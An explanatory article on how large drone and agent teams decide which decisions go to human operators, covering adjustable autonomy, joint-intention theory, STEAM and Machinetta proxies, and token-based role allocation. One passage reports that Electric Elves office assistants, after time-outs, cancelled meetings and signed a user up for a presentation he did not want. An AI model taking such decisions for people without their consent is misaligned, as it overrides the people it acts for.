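# How large drone teams decide which decisions to send to their human operators

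## Why drones in a large team ask for help

A drone team is a group of unmanned aircraft that carry out one mission together under the supervision of a few people, called operators. Onboard software steers the aircraft, avoids collisions and divides up the tasks, while the operators set the goals and make any decisions the software can't make or isn't allowed to make. Nobody can follow dozens of aircraft closely enough to notice every such decision, so the team needs a way to identify these decisions, send them to an operator, and act sensibly until the answer comes. People who run many language-model agents at once now face a similar problem.

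Suppose two operators supervise 80 drones (the team size in an early simulation of munitions) in a search for hostile vehicles. Within one minute, one drone's camera picture freezes. A group of six drones on its way to survey a bridge loses two, and the remaining four can cover only one bank of the river. Another drone finds a truck that its software classifies as hostile, but the mission's rules forbid a strike without a person's permission. Each event triggers a help request, a message in which a robot or agent hands a problem or decision to a person, but both operators are already busy.

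The two operators don't have time to watch all 80 drones and step in when they see trouble. If each operator watches 40 drones and looks at each one for 15 seconds, a full round takes ten minutes. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes a planning system from 2011, OPS-USERS, in which the planner on each vehicle ran about once a second. At that rate, a drone plans about 600 times between one look and the next.

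The information is also scattered across the team. In OPS-USERS, each vehicle bids for the tasks that would add most to its own plan, neighbors compare bids, and the highest bidder keeps the task. The vehicles need only the bids to allocate tasks, so they don't have to tell one another where they are. Two of them can swap tasks without waiting for the ground station, and no vehicle plans for the whole fleet. This makes the team fast and hard to break, but the reasons for what it is doing are spread over many processors. In *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) wrote that a team is harder to supervise than a single machine because this information is scattered and because events continue while a decision is pending.

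Even when all the information is collected on one screen, the operator still has to keep track of it. Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009), in *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, reported that people who guided search-and-rescue robots by setting waypoints, the points a robot should drive to, were at or over their limits with 12 robots. With aircraft, operators can have trouble with even fewer vehicles. In *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations* (McGuire and Monarrez, 2021), five of six operators violated airspace when managing more than one ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. These results may not hold for other interfaces or levels of autonomy, and six people is a very small sample. Still, they make it seem unlikely that a bigger display would let two people keep track of 80 machines.

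The software therefore has to settle which decisions need a person, which person gets each one, in what order the operator takes them, and what the drone does meanwhile. A routing rule covers the first three. What the drone does meanwhile depends on who has the right to make the decision at each moment. Under an arrangement called adjustable autonomy, that right can move between machine and person during a mission.

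Researchers first worked out adjustable autonomy for one machine and one user. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) lists the tests that earlier systems used to decide when to ask for help. One system asked when the expected benefit of asking exceeded that of acting alone, and another when its uncertainty was high. Others asked when a mistake could do serious harm, or when the machine lacked the ability to decide. All of these tests weigh the benefit of a better decision against the nuisance of interrupting someone. In a team, asking can also hold up everyone else whose work depends on the answer, and Scerri and colleagues built their definition of the problem around this. In their definition, an agent's role in a joint activity requires a decision that several parties, including the agent, could make, and the other members'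 roles limit how late it can come. The agent can pass the decision to one of those parties or change the team's arrangements, for instance by postponing the joint task. It has no guarantee of when an answer will come or how good it will be, and if it asked by email, it may be unable to tell whether the person has read the request.

### Rescue, judgment and authority

The three requests in the example look alike in an operator's inbox, but the harm from a late reply and the meaning of no reply differ from case to case.

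The drone with the frozen camera needs rescue: something has gone wrong that it cannot put right by itself. Sycara (2016), in a lecture on multi-robot teams, listed failures of this sort along with the time an operator needs to resolve them. A robot that an obstacle has stopped takes a short time, and so does a frozen video feed. A robot that carries out commands two or three seconds late takes longer, and one whose position no longer updates on the map takes longest. While the robot waits, the team is a member short. If no one answers, the robot stays stuck, since it has no decision to fall back on, although its teammates may be able to take over its work. (A ground robot can at least sit still. An aircraft uses up fuel or battery while it waits.)

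The group at the bridge needs an operator's judgment. Its software could decide whether to drop the plan, but perhaps less well than a person who has some idea of why the bridge matters. Waiting for an answer delays the whole group and any other drones whose tasks depend on the survey. After some minutes, a mediocre decision by the software is worth more than a good one that has not arrived, so the software should eventually decide if the operator doesn't reply.

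A drone that has found a possible target, such as a truck, needs a human's authority to attack it. In OPS-USERS, as Cummings and colleagues describe it, the operator had to verify that a target was hostile and then approve the release of the weapon. Verifying the target is partly a matter of judgment, and a good enough classifier might one day do it better than a tired operator. The operator would still have to approve the release, because the rule sets who may decide, however well a machine could do it. Under such a rule, the drone can't fire until the operator approves, even though the truck may drive away in the meantime. The rest of the mission can continue during the wait. The vehicles in OPS-USERS kept searching without operator input, and could carry out their plans when the link to the ground station failed.

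Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, classify human-robot tasks by the complexity of the control they require, which helps a designer choose a form of control. For deciding what a drone does when nobody replies, it is more useful to classify requests by what a missing reply means. A system that waited five minutes on every request and then let the machine choose would do little for the stuck drone, though it might suit the group at the bridge. It would also permit the drone with the truck in view to fire because nobody had answered.

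### From office assistants to drone teams

A five-minute limit like this one caused trouble in an office well before anyone tried the idea on aircraft. Around 2000, a group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute built Electric Elves, a team of software assistants for its own staff. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) report in *Electric Elves* that the team had almost a dozen agents, which ran continually for seven months. Each assistant, called Friday, acted for one person. It rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations, ordered lunch, and contacted the user through a workstation, mobile phone or handheld organizer. The hardest decision it regularly faced was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but Friday could not keep asking.

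In the first version, Friday learned from examples. It recorded about a dozen facts about each situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should handle such cases alone in future. When it met a case that it had learned to hand over, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues waited in the meeting room without hearing anything. The developers then added the limit, so that Friday acted on its own after five minutes without a reply.

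Performance improved, but some dramatic failures followed while the system was running around the clock, four of which Scerri and colleagues describe. Tambe's assistant had generalized too far from its examples and cancelled a meeting with the division director. Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when a time-out forced a choice. One assistant delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. It was applying a learned rule correctly but did not account for the nuisance to everyone else. After another time-out, the system signed Tambe up for a presentation he did not want to give.

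The developers concluded that two rigid rules, waiting for the person and taking the decision back at a fixed time, had both failed. Their replacement planned several steps ahead, weighing the drawbacks of each. It could ask, postpone the meeting to give the user more time, ask again, and only then decide for itself. The developers reported that it made many thousands of decisions and behaved sensibly throughout. The users were the researchers themselves and the worst outcome was a wasted afternoon, so the episode is better evidence of how a time-out can go wrong than of how safe the replacement would be elsewhere.

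Scerri and colleagues (2004) then applied the planned sequences to teams of many unmanned aircraft and a few humans. They also turned each piece of coordination work into an explicit role, so that the software could reason about whether a person should fill it. In *Coordinating very large groups of wide area search munitions*, Scerri, Liao and colleagues (2004) simulated 200 of these munitions, which found and destroyed ground targets in support of a manned aircraft. Each is an expendable flying weapon that searches an area and destroys itself in hitting a target. Lewis, Polvichai and colleagues (2006), in *Scaling-up Human Control for Large UAV Teams*, call the weapon a cross between an unmanned aircraft and a munition, and suggest that it might also scout, relay radio messages or assess damage. Adding weapons to the team introduced requests for authority into this research.

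Later work focused more on the human operators. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) addressed two problems. A human and an agent may see the situation so differently that their decisions conflict, and the time the human will take can't be known in advance. In the 2009 search-and-rescue study, Lee and colleagues gave 24 robots to pairs of operators. In some pairs, each operator controlled 12 robots, while in others the two shared all 24, as call-center staff share incoming calls. The pairs who divided the robots searched somewhat larger areas but found no more victims, so pooling alone did not relieve the operators. Cummings and colleagues found that human guidance raised performance by up to 50 percent even when the vehicles could plan for themselves, though not significantly on tasks that needed fast, exact calculation.

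Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe in *HECTOR* that most research either leaves out the human or studies only very small teams. In their simulation, one operator supervised 80 robots through 30 tasks and 450 subtasks. Much of the communication there goes from the operator to the robots, to add or cancel missions, change priorities and deadlines, and reassign robots.

### How many drones one person supervises today

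In everyday military use, it still usually takes more than one person to run a drone. Unless it follows a pre-programmed path, even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted by The Straits Times in 2026. The article's clearest combat example of one person controlling several drones is from September 2025, when the Ukrainian firm Swarmer reportedly had its first success with a single operator in charge of one scout and two bombers. The operator found the target with the scout, and the bombers engaged it automatically. Swarmer says it has tested swarms of up to 25 drones, but some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the radio networks between drones are hard to scale up. Ukraine reportedly used 300 to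 400 drones in one operation in March 2026, but that count doesn't show how many people were flying them.

Some civilian pilots are now allowed to oversee a similar number of drones. In September 2025 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, allowed the Las Vegas police to have one pilot oversee up to four drones at once. The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026, and 12 more public safety agencies followed. Skydio, which makes the drones, reports these approvals in a sponsored text, *The BVLOS revolution continues*. The uses it describes suggest that the pilot often attends to fewer than four drones. In one, a fresh drone replaces another whose battery is low, and the software handles both trips while the pilot concentrates on the emergency.

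Demonstrations have gone much further. Flaherty's *Helping operators track bigger swarms* reports US research in which one operator managed up to 100 ground and aerial robots. Chinese state television has shown a system called Atlas whose command vehicle can reportedly manage 96 drones, though SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* says nobody has independently verified this. The American company Swarm Aero says one person will be able to manage 35 of its Gamera aircraft, each with a wingspan of about 22 meters. Chip.pl's *Jeden operator i 35 latających kolosów. Gamera chce zastąpić legendarne wojskowe uzbrojenie* (2026) adds that one operator used the control software in a US Navy exercise to coordinate several kinds of air and sea craft, though the exercise did not involve 35 Gameras.

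The Pentagon is still choosing its own system. In January 2026 it opened a competition, worth up to $100 million, for software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department said on November 19 that the program had advanced. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* explains that the rounds get harder and include live testing, and that the department will publish results only after the competition ends.

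Outside trials, the public record currently supports about three or four drones per person, compared with claims of 25 to 100 in tests. Part of that gap is probably due to how many decisions each system leaves to its operator. In the Chinese footage, the software reportedly identified by itself which of three similar targets was the command vehicle, then launched the drones that struck it, whereas Swarmer's operator had to find the target. Developers can claim more drones per person for a system that sends fewer decisions to its operator, whether or not it makes those decisions well.

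## Team proxies and joint intentions

Drones can send fewer decisions to their operator only if they settle the rest among themselves, which requires keeping one another informed. If one drone in the group flying to the bridge finds that the bridge has collapsed, the others will keep flying there until they hear about it. In the 2004 munition simulations, each team member had a program called a proxy that handled such messages. The proxies' rules are based on a theory from around 1990 about what it means for people to do something together.

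### What a joint commitment requires

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers on a busy road act at the same time and coordinate by signs and rules, but only the drivers in a convoy are a team. Each driver in the convoy intends to do his part and knows that the others intend to do theirs, but this may not fully explain what makes them a team.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, argue that this is not enough. In their example, driver A leads driver B until B knows his way home. If A realizes he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the intention to lead B there, and nothing in the agreement stops him from speeding off. The convoy can also fail when neither driver gives up. B may stop because of engine trouble, and A may conclude that B now knows the way. B can foresee that mistake, so he may be afraid to stop.

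Their remedy is a stronger state called a joint persistent goal. It relies on mutual belief: each member believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal, for a given reason, when three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that they have not yet achieved the goal.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want to achieve it.
3. Until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer holds, they go on mutually believing that each has it as at least a "weak goal".

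A member has a weak goal if it is pursuing the goal in the ordinary way, or if it has privately found that the goal is achieved or impossible and is trying to make this mutually believed. The second case creates the duty to inform. People acting alone can drop a goal once they discover it is impossible, but in a team, one member may find out while the rest keep working. The team can't simply agree that the commitment ends when mutual belief in the goal does, because then any doubt about a teammate would end it, as in the failed convoy. So the member who finds out stops pursuing the goal but takes on a new commitment to inform the others, which lasts until they know too.

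In return, the others can keep working without constantly checking on that member, since they can count on being told if their work has become pointless. The theory also explains why a member may refuse to do its part when a partner can't do the rest, since doing only one part would be useless, like lifting one end of a piano.

Levesque and colleagues assume that members can always reach mutual belief eventually, and they explicitly set aside cases where communication is impossible. That is a large exception for drones, which lose their radio links to jamming and terrain. The theory partly addresses this by allowing the reason for a goal to include an expiry time. If a group of drones agrees before takeoff to abandon the survey at noon, each can do so without exchanging messages, provided that their clocks are synchronized.

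### STEAM: the duty to inform as software

In the mid-1990s Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California wrote programs to fly simulated attack helicopters in a military training system. A company of up to eight helicopters flew to a holding point and waited while one or two scouts examined the position ahead. At first the developers wrote a separate coordination plan for each situation they could foresee, such as a scout reporting that the position was clear.

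In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe (1997) lists what went wrong as the missions became more complex. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. A commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving his company at the battle position. One helicopter destroyed an enemy vehicle but didn't tell the others, who then planned a long detour around it. The developers could add a special plan for a failure only after seeing it, and new failures kept appearing.

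Their replacement was STEAM, a set of 283 general rules that any team plan could use. The leader broadcasts a request, each member confirms in turn, and the plan begins only when everyone has confirmed. This prevents one pilot from flying off before the rest have read their orders. Each program then keeps a private record of what it has observed and a separate one of what the team mutually believes.

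Every team plan lists the conditions that would make it achieved, unachievable or irrelevant. When a program's private record matches one of these conditions and its team record doesn't yet contain the fact, the program broadcasts the fact and ends the plan. This duty comes from the theory. In the version Tambe adopted from earlier work, it also applies when a member privately learns that the reason for the goal has gone. For instance, a pilot program that detects tanks on the route sends the others a message that ends the current flight plan and gives the tanks' position and direction, so that the whole company, and not just that pilot, can evade them.

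STEAM also divides a plan into roles, which are tasks for single members or subteams. The programmer specifies whether the plan needs all of its roles or only some, and which roles depend on others. If a member fails in a role that the plan requires, the whole team commits to a repair. The programs search for a member with the right abilities and no equally critical duties, and that member announces the change and drops its old role. If the only scout has crashed and no member can replace it, the company returns home instead of waiting indefinitely.

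All these messages take up radio time and may reveal the team to an enemy. The theory requires a member to bring about mutual belief, though, and if the others probably know already, it may not need to send anything. STEAM therefore compares the cost of a message, C_c, with the expected loss from silence. That loss is the probability that the others don't know, τ, times the damage if they act on the old plan, C_mt. The program sends the message if

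τ × C_mt > C_c.

In clear weather, all the pilots can see that they have passed a waypoint, and it matters little if one doesn't notice, so nobody reports it. They probably all see the enemy tanks too, but a mistake there could be disastrous, so the program reports them anyway.

Often it isn't clear whether an event ends the plan. If δ is the probability that it does, and C_n the cost of a false alarm, the condition becomes

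δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n.

Suppose that a message costs 1, acting on the old plan costs 50, and there is a 10 percent chance that the others have missed the tanks. If the tanks certainly block the route, the expected loss from silence is 5, and the program should send the message. If there is only a 30 percent chance that they do, and a needless detour costs 10, the left side falls to 1.5 and the right side rises to 8. The program should not end the plan, but it can send a weaker message that warns of a threat and leaves the plan running. (These numbers are only an illustration. STEAM itself used the values low, medium and high, and its designers had to supply the costs.)

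Tambe compared this selective team with a cautious team that always communicated and a reckless one that sent a message only when a mistake would have very serious consequences. The cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the selective team to carry out the same mission. Each team ran on a single workstation, and the cautious team could no longer run in real time with more than six helicopters. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position because it had not sent a necessary message. In a transport mission, it succeeded with only one or two messages, but it failed in a modified test where the transport helicopters arrived late.

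STEAM-based teams took part in about ten large simulated exercises, and expert human pilots judged them favorably. All the rules carried over from the attack missions to the transport missions, but only 38 percent carried over to simulated robot soccer. The simulated soccer players were bad at recognizing when a teammate had failed, for example in a pass, and the repair rules are of little use without that information.

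### A separate program for each member

STEAM's rules sat inside each pilot program, so a developer who wanted to add someone else's software to the team had to rewrite that software. In *Toward Team-Oriented Programming*, Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues (1999) moved the rules into a separate program for each member, called a TEAMCORE wrapper. The wrapper only coordinated and could not sense or act in the world. The programmer now wrote a team-oriented program instead of the messages themselves. It specified who belonged to each subteam, what the team's goals were, when each goal started and ended, and which tasks had to wait for other tasks.

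They tried this on a simulated evacuation of civilians from a hostile area. The team had at least eleven members, including eight helicopter pilots, a route planner and a program that gathered information about threats. The members used four programming languages and two operating systems. The human commander was not a full member but supplied the landing zone and other key points through an interface program.

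Because the wrapper was separate from the pilot program, it held the team plan but could observe nothing, while the pilot program could observe that a helicopter had crashed but might have no record that the helicopter belonged to its team. Pynadath and colleagues had the wrapper use the plan's ending conditions to work out which events mattered, then request reports of them from the pilot program. If the pilot were a person, each request would take up some of their attention.

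Electric Elves, the office system whose assistants cancelled the wrong meetings, used TEAMCORE proxies to coordinate people. The later Machinetta proxies brought robots, software agents and people into one team.

### One target, from discovery to the end of the plan

A Machinetta proxy has five parts. The communication part handles messages to and from other proxies. The coordination part starts and ends plans and decides who must be told about them. The state part is the proxy's memory. The adjustable-autonomy part determines whether the proxy may make a decision itself or must leave it to its team member. The last part is the interface to that member, and it is the only part that must differ between drones, software and people.

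Suppose a drone finds a hostile truck. The drone's own software passes the detection to the interface, which records it in the proxy's state. The coordination part compares the state with a set of plan templates. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* explains that a proxy typically creates a plan from a template during the mission, when the template's starting conditions are met. A large team can carry out many plans from the same template at once, such as one firefighting plan for each fire. Here the detection meets the conditions for an attack plan with three roles: approving the strike, carrying it out, and checking the damage. The strike has to wait for approval, and the damage check has to wait for the strike.

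The communication part now sends out the roles, which travel from proxy to proxy as messages called tokens until a suitable member takes them. A proxy that receives the strike role checks whether its drone has a weapon and enough fuel to reach the target. The approval role goes to an operator's proxy, and because the mission's rules reserve this decision for a person, the interface displays a request on the operator's screen. When he approves, his proxy sends the approval to the striking drone's proxy. For many other roles, the adjustable-autonomy part of the operator's proxy could weigh the likely delay against the value of his judgment and perhaps answer for him.

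After the strike, the drone checking the damage sees the truck on fire. Its proxy records this, finds that it matches the plan's condition for success, and informs the proxies of the other members with roles in the plan. Those proxies delete the roles, which frees their drones for other work. The proxies do the same if the truck escapes into a tunnel, which makes the plan unachievable, or if the operator learns that the truck belongs to an aid agency, which removes the reason for the attack. In the last case, the operator has to tell his proxy.

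### Why people have proxies too

Each person has a proxy, as each drone does, so the other proxies can offer a role to either in the same way. The proxy also spares the person most of the messages. According to *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*, the proxies make the overwhelming majority of coordination decisions and refer only key ones to human operators. People differ in how much they want to hear about coordination and in which decisions they will leave to software, and each person's proxy can have its own settings.

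This requires the operator's proxy to have a reasonably accurate description of what he can do, a way to reach him, and a way to check whether he has done what he agreed to do. The operator doesn't need to know about joint intentions or keep track of what the team mutually believes.

Schurr and colleagues point to disaster-response simulations in which human advice sometimes made the team perform worse. A person may have a better view of the whole disaster but lack an up-to-date picture of what each agent faces. They conclude that a team cannot blindly accept or reject human input. A proxy that simply passed on its operator's decisions would be accepting them blindly.

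Machinetta was later used in a project for military ground teams. *Multiagent Adjustable Autonomy Framework (MAAF) for multi-robot, multi-human teams* (Freedy, Sert and colleagues, 2008) describes a system for tactical maneuvers by mixed teams of robots, software agents and people. Machinetta helped to allocate roles and share tasks among them, with people and robots as "equal team partners". In a proxy system, this equality concerns how members join plans and receive roles, and a robot need not have the same right as a person to approve a strike. The company Perceptronics Solutions led the work under the first phase of a US research program for small businesses. Freedy and colleagues report an initial demonstration of technical feasibility in a simulated scenario. This is some evidence that a mixed team can run on this architecture, but it doesn't show much about how soldiers would behave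 in one.

### When people don't keep their commitments

How soldiers would behave matters because people often don't do what the theory requires of a committed team member. An operator may decide that the bridge no longer matters and tell nobody, or agree to check a video feed and then forget. By the theory's standard, he may never have been part of a joint commitment. Levesque and colleagues hold that there is no joint commitment if either party is even suspicious of the other's goals, and they offer no test for recognizing a sincere commitment.

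The designers therefore give the commitments to the proxies. If an operator forgets the plan, his proxy still has a record of the role he accepted and the teammates who depend on it. The proxy can remind him, tell the others that he has withdrawn, or help find a replacement. The team relies on the person only to perform the role, and on software to handle the messages around it.

This seems to me a good way to pass on information, but the proxy has to get the information first. When a simulated helicopter is destroyed, its teammates can observe that its role has failed, but there may be nothing to observe when an operator loses interest or changes his mind. The Electric Elves assistants had the same problem with their users' meetings. In such cases, the proxy replaces the person's commitment with an estimate of what he will do, which it can improve only by interrupting him.

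If an operator hasn't answered in the usual time, his proxy could limit the damage by using something like STEAM's threat message to warn the others that his role may fail, without claiming that it has. With such a warning, the colleagues in the Electric Elves meeting room still wouldn't have known whether the missing user was coming, but they could have started without him.

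## Passing tasks among hundreds of drones with tokens

In STEAM, a pilot program decided whether to send a message partly by estimating what information its teammates already had. This works for eight helicopters, but Xu (2007), in *Token-Based Approach for Scalable Team Coordination*, argues that it fails in a team of several hundred. No drone has the bandwidth to keep a current record of all the others, and in some settings it may not even have a count of its teammates. A drone needs those records to determine which teammates need a message, but it can build them only by exchanging more messages.

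The team could avoid this guesswork by telling everyone everything. If each of 10 drones reports one change to each of the others, they send 90 reports. A team of 400 would send 159,600, since the number grows roughly with the square of the team's size. One radio transmission can reach many receivers at once, but Xu points out that large teams also tend to be more spread out, so signals are weaker and more messages need relays.

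Alternatively, one computer could collect a report from each drone and send back an assignment, which takes only about two messages per drone. Xu objects that a single computer can't listen to and direct hundreds of drones over a limited link, that the search for a good joint plan takes too long, and that the whole team stops if an enemy destroys that computer.

Tokens let the team work without the broadcasts or the central computer. The idea comes from computer networks in which machines pass around a token and each may transmit only while holding it. In a drone team, a token can stand for a role, a resource such as a block of airspace, or a piece of information. Each role token has only one copy, and the drone that keeps it is responsible for the role. Two drones therefore can't take the same role by accident, even if they don't consult each other.

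### How LA-DCOP fills a role

Scerri, Farinelli and colleagues (2004), in *Token Approach for Role Allocation in Extreme Teams*, built an algorithm called LA-DCOP on this idea. DCOP stands for "distributed constraint optimization problem", in which many programs each choose one part of a solution and together try to get the best total result within certain limits. Here, the limits are that each role goes to one member and that no member takes on more than its resources allow.

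Suppose a plan needs a drone to film the north bank of a river. The algorithm fills the role as follows:

1. A proxy creates a token that describes the role and sets a minimum capability, called the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The proxy that receives the token compares the threshold with its own drone's capability for this role, which might depend on the drone's camera and its distance from the river.
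3. If the drone is capable enough and has the resources to spare, the proxy keeps the token.
4. If the drone could do the new role only by dropping an old one, the proxy keeps whichever is worth more to the team and passes the other on.
5. If the drone isn't capable enough, the proxy passes the token to another member, whose proxy goes through the same checks.

This process doesn't look for the best drone in the team. It stops at the first one that is good enough and free, so the result depends heavily on the threshold. If capability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a threshold T rules out a fraction T of the drones. Each visit then succeeds with probability 1 − T, and the token needs on average

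1 / (1 − T)

visits. A threshold of 0.8 takes about 5 visits and one of 0.95 about 20. The drones that accept have an average capability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.975 in the second, so the team sends four times as many messages for a fairly small improvement. This calculation ignores busy drones and repeat visits. If half the drones are busy, the averages double to 10 and 40. Some searches also last much longer than the average: with a threshold of 0.95, 36 percent of tokens are still looking for a taker after 20 visits.

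To choose a sensible threshold, the designer has to know roughly how capable the team is and how much work it has. LA-DCOP uses probabilistic information about the team to guide the search. Because this information may be wrong, Xu's version lowers the threshold slightly after each refusal. If the threshold starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.05 each time, the token in the example needs only about 5.3 visits, and the drone that accepts it has an average capability of 0.87. A constant threshold of 0.8 does slightly better on both counts, so a designer who knew the true spread of capabilities would have no reason to let the threshold fall. A falling threshold helps when the designer has overestimated the team, because if no drone scored above 0.9, none could ever accept a token with a constant threshold of 0.95.

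As in STEAM, a plan may need all of its roles filled. If two drones have to film both banks at the same moment, the one that takes its role first may wait for a partner that never comes. Two such plans can block each other if each has claimed a drone that the other needs. LA-DCOP deals with this by first sending out provisional tokens. A proxy that keeps one reports to the proxy in charge of the plan that its drone would take the role, and the drone can do other work in the meantime. Once every role has at least one such drone, the proxy in charge confirms one for each role and releases any others.

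Scerri and colleagues ran LA-DCOP on fully distributed teams of up to 200 proxies, which they describe as a tenfold increase in scale, and found that it compared favorably with earlier algorithms for allocating roles. The result shows that this kind of role allocation can run at that size without a central scheduler, but not how well 200 real aircraft would do the work.

### Using earlier tokens to steer later ones

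The calculation above assumes that each proxy picks the next drone blindly. In 2005, Xu, Scerri and colleagues showed in *An Integrated Token-Based Algorithm for Scalable Coordination* how a proxy could use the tokens it had already seen to make a better guess.

In their system, each drone exchanges tokens with only a few fixed acquaintances, four on average. They arrange the links as a small-world network, in which a short chain of acquaintances connects any two members, as among people. Because each drone has so few neighbors, it receives many tokens from each and can learn about the drones beyond them. When Xu later linked every member to every other, the team sent more than 100 times as many messages as it did with a grid and gained very little.

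Every token carries a list of the members it has visited. When a report about the river arrives from one neighbor, somebody in that direction is probably working near the river, so that neighbor is a good choice for other tokens about it. A role token suggests the opposite, because the drones on its path have refused the role and would probably refuse a similar one. For airspace and other resources, the threshold rises while a member holds the resource and falls when a member passes it on, so a high threshold suggests that drones in that direction have been using the resource.

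For each token, the proxy keeps a probability that each acquaintance is the best one to send it to. It uses these clues to update the probabilities. For every earlier token it received, it multiplies the probability for the acquaintance that sent it by a relevance factor, which is above 1 if the earlier token makes that acquaintance a more promising choice and below 1 if it makes it a less promising one. Finally, the proxy reduces the probability for the acquaintance that just sent the current token almost to zero, to avoid sending it straight back, and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

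Xu and colleagues give an example with five acquaintances, which can be applied to the river. A proxy with the filming token starts by giving acquaintances A to E probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. B once sent it a report about the river, with a relevance of 1.2, so B's probability is multiplied by 1.2 and rises to 0.48. C once sent it a similar filming role that others had refused, with a relevance of 0.4, so C's probability falls to 0.08. E is excluded because the current token came from it. Rescaling the remaining probabilities gives A 0.12, B 0.56, C 0.09 and D 0.23, and the proxy sends the token to B.

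This rule is quick because the proxy only has to multiply a few numbers, but it ignores why a drone refused a task and how old the token is. A refusal from a drone without a camera counts the same as one from a drone that was busy at the time. Neighbors may therefore still send work elsewhere ten minutes after the busy drone becomes free.

The guesses don't have to be very good. Suppose a token is 30 links from the right drone, and each move takes it one link closer or one link further away. If a fraction p of the moves are in the right direction, it needs on average 30 / (2p − 1) moves. That is 300 moves at 55 percent, 150 at 60 percent and 75 at 70 percent. Xu found the same pattern in a simulated lattice of 800,000 members, where a success rate slightly above one half greatly reduced the number of messages.

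The proxies need some experience before they can guess. In one of Xu's tests with 400 members, the destination first sent out 20 related tokens, each of which could make 50 moves. That could mean 1,000 messages before the token of interest started moving, so the method makes most sense when the team would have sent the earlier tokens anyway.

### Tests against random passing and auctions

Xu and colleagues tested the full method on 400 simulated drones that searched a hostile area. The drones detected 200 pieces of information, which could set off up to 50 plans with four roles each. To take a role, a drone had to be close to the right region and hold one of the three tokens for its airspace. The team earned 10 points each time it completed all four roles in a plan. Over 100 trials, teams that learned from every type of token scored almost twice as much as teams that passed tokens at random,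 and they reached any given score with fewer messages. Teams that learned from only one type came in between these two.

In a further test with 200 to 800 drones, the number of messages per drone stayed roughly constant as the team grew. That is far better than if every drone told all the others everything, which would make the number grow with the team. However, the conditions were otherwise identical, so the larger teams apparently had the same 50 plans to carry out. If so, a team of 800 sent about four times as many messages as a team of 200 to earn the same score.

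Random passing is also a weak baseline. In his thesis, Xu compared token passing with a stronger one, an auction in which one member announces roles and resources, takes bids from the others, and picks the combination of bids that is best for the team. He used 100 simulated members and, in most tests, 1,000 time steps. When he raised the number of roles from 50 to 500, the team earned more with the auction, but with tokens it earned over half as much while sending about a tenth of the messages.

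Auctions did less well when the members were specialists. As the number of skills rose from 3 to 30, fewer members could bid for each role and the auction's reward fell. The reward from token passing hardly changed, although the tokens had to travel further to reach the right specialist. Xu also tried a hybrid in which the auctioneer sent its announcements as tokens to the most likely bidders. When resources were scarce, the hybrid got about the same reward as the ordinary auction with half as many messages.

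Whether half the reward for a tenth of the messages is acceptable depends on the mission. Xu observes that a drone team can tolerate missing one enemy vehicle, whereas a rescue team that misses one victim has failed. The comparison measured only reward and messages, so it did not count the advantage of working without an auctioneer, whose loss would stop the allocation. All of these tests used abstract simulators, and Xu acknowledges that he had not yet tried the algorithm in a realistic setting.

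### What no single drone can see

Since no drone has a picture of the whole team, several may react to the same event and start duplicate plans without knowing about one another. This could waste fuel on a second survey or, more seriously, send two munitions at the same truck. In Xu's simulation of a 500-drone team, members started an average of 156 plans per run, of which 132 were duplicates. The team caught all but about two, because drones with a role in a plan keep their acquaintances informed about it, which makes it likely that some member hears of both versions and can have one stopped. In a simulation of a more general team of 500, about 3 of 41 duplicates got through.

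Unfilled roles can be harder to notice. Xu also limits how many times a token can move, so that it doesn't circulate forever. When a role token reaches this limit, the drones stop passing it and nobody does the job. His routing rule has no step for reporting this. The list of refusals is inside the token, so the proxy that created it can't tell whether a drone is about to accept the role or half the team has already refused it. In later designs, a role that stays unfilled is a reason to ask a person.

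The operator can't easily predict the team's behavior either. Scerri, Xu and colleagues (2007) report in *Challenges in Building Very Large Teams* that tokens can move in very complex ways, and that someone has to tune the settings that control this movement for each scenario. They trained a neural network to estimate how the settings would affect performance, so that an operator could configure the team quickly and change the settings during a mission. This gives the operator some control over the team as a whole, but it doesn't show which drone a particular role has reached.

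### Leaders instead of tokens

A recent method for much larger teams centralizes more of the information. In *Extremely Large Collective Coalition Formation*, Pusalkar and Adams (2026) divide robots into groups with identical capabilities, and each group picks a leader at random. The leaders exchange their current versions of the whole assignment and move their followers between tasks until no leader can improve the result by changing only its own group's allocation. With ten capabilities and at most two per robot, there can be no more than 55 leaders, regardless of team size.

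In the hardest case, with 10,000 simulated robots and 5,000 tasks, the leaders exchanged an average of 6.5 megabytes in total. An earlier method in which every robot negotiated needed about 5,700 megabytes. The leaders found the best possible assignment in every setting except the one with 1,000 robots, ten tasks and two capabilities per robot, where they reached 89.5 percent of the maximum on average. But the hardest case took over 24 hours to compute, while assigning 100 tasks to 10,000 robots with one capability each took nine seconds.

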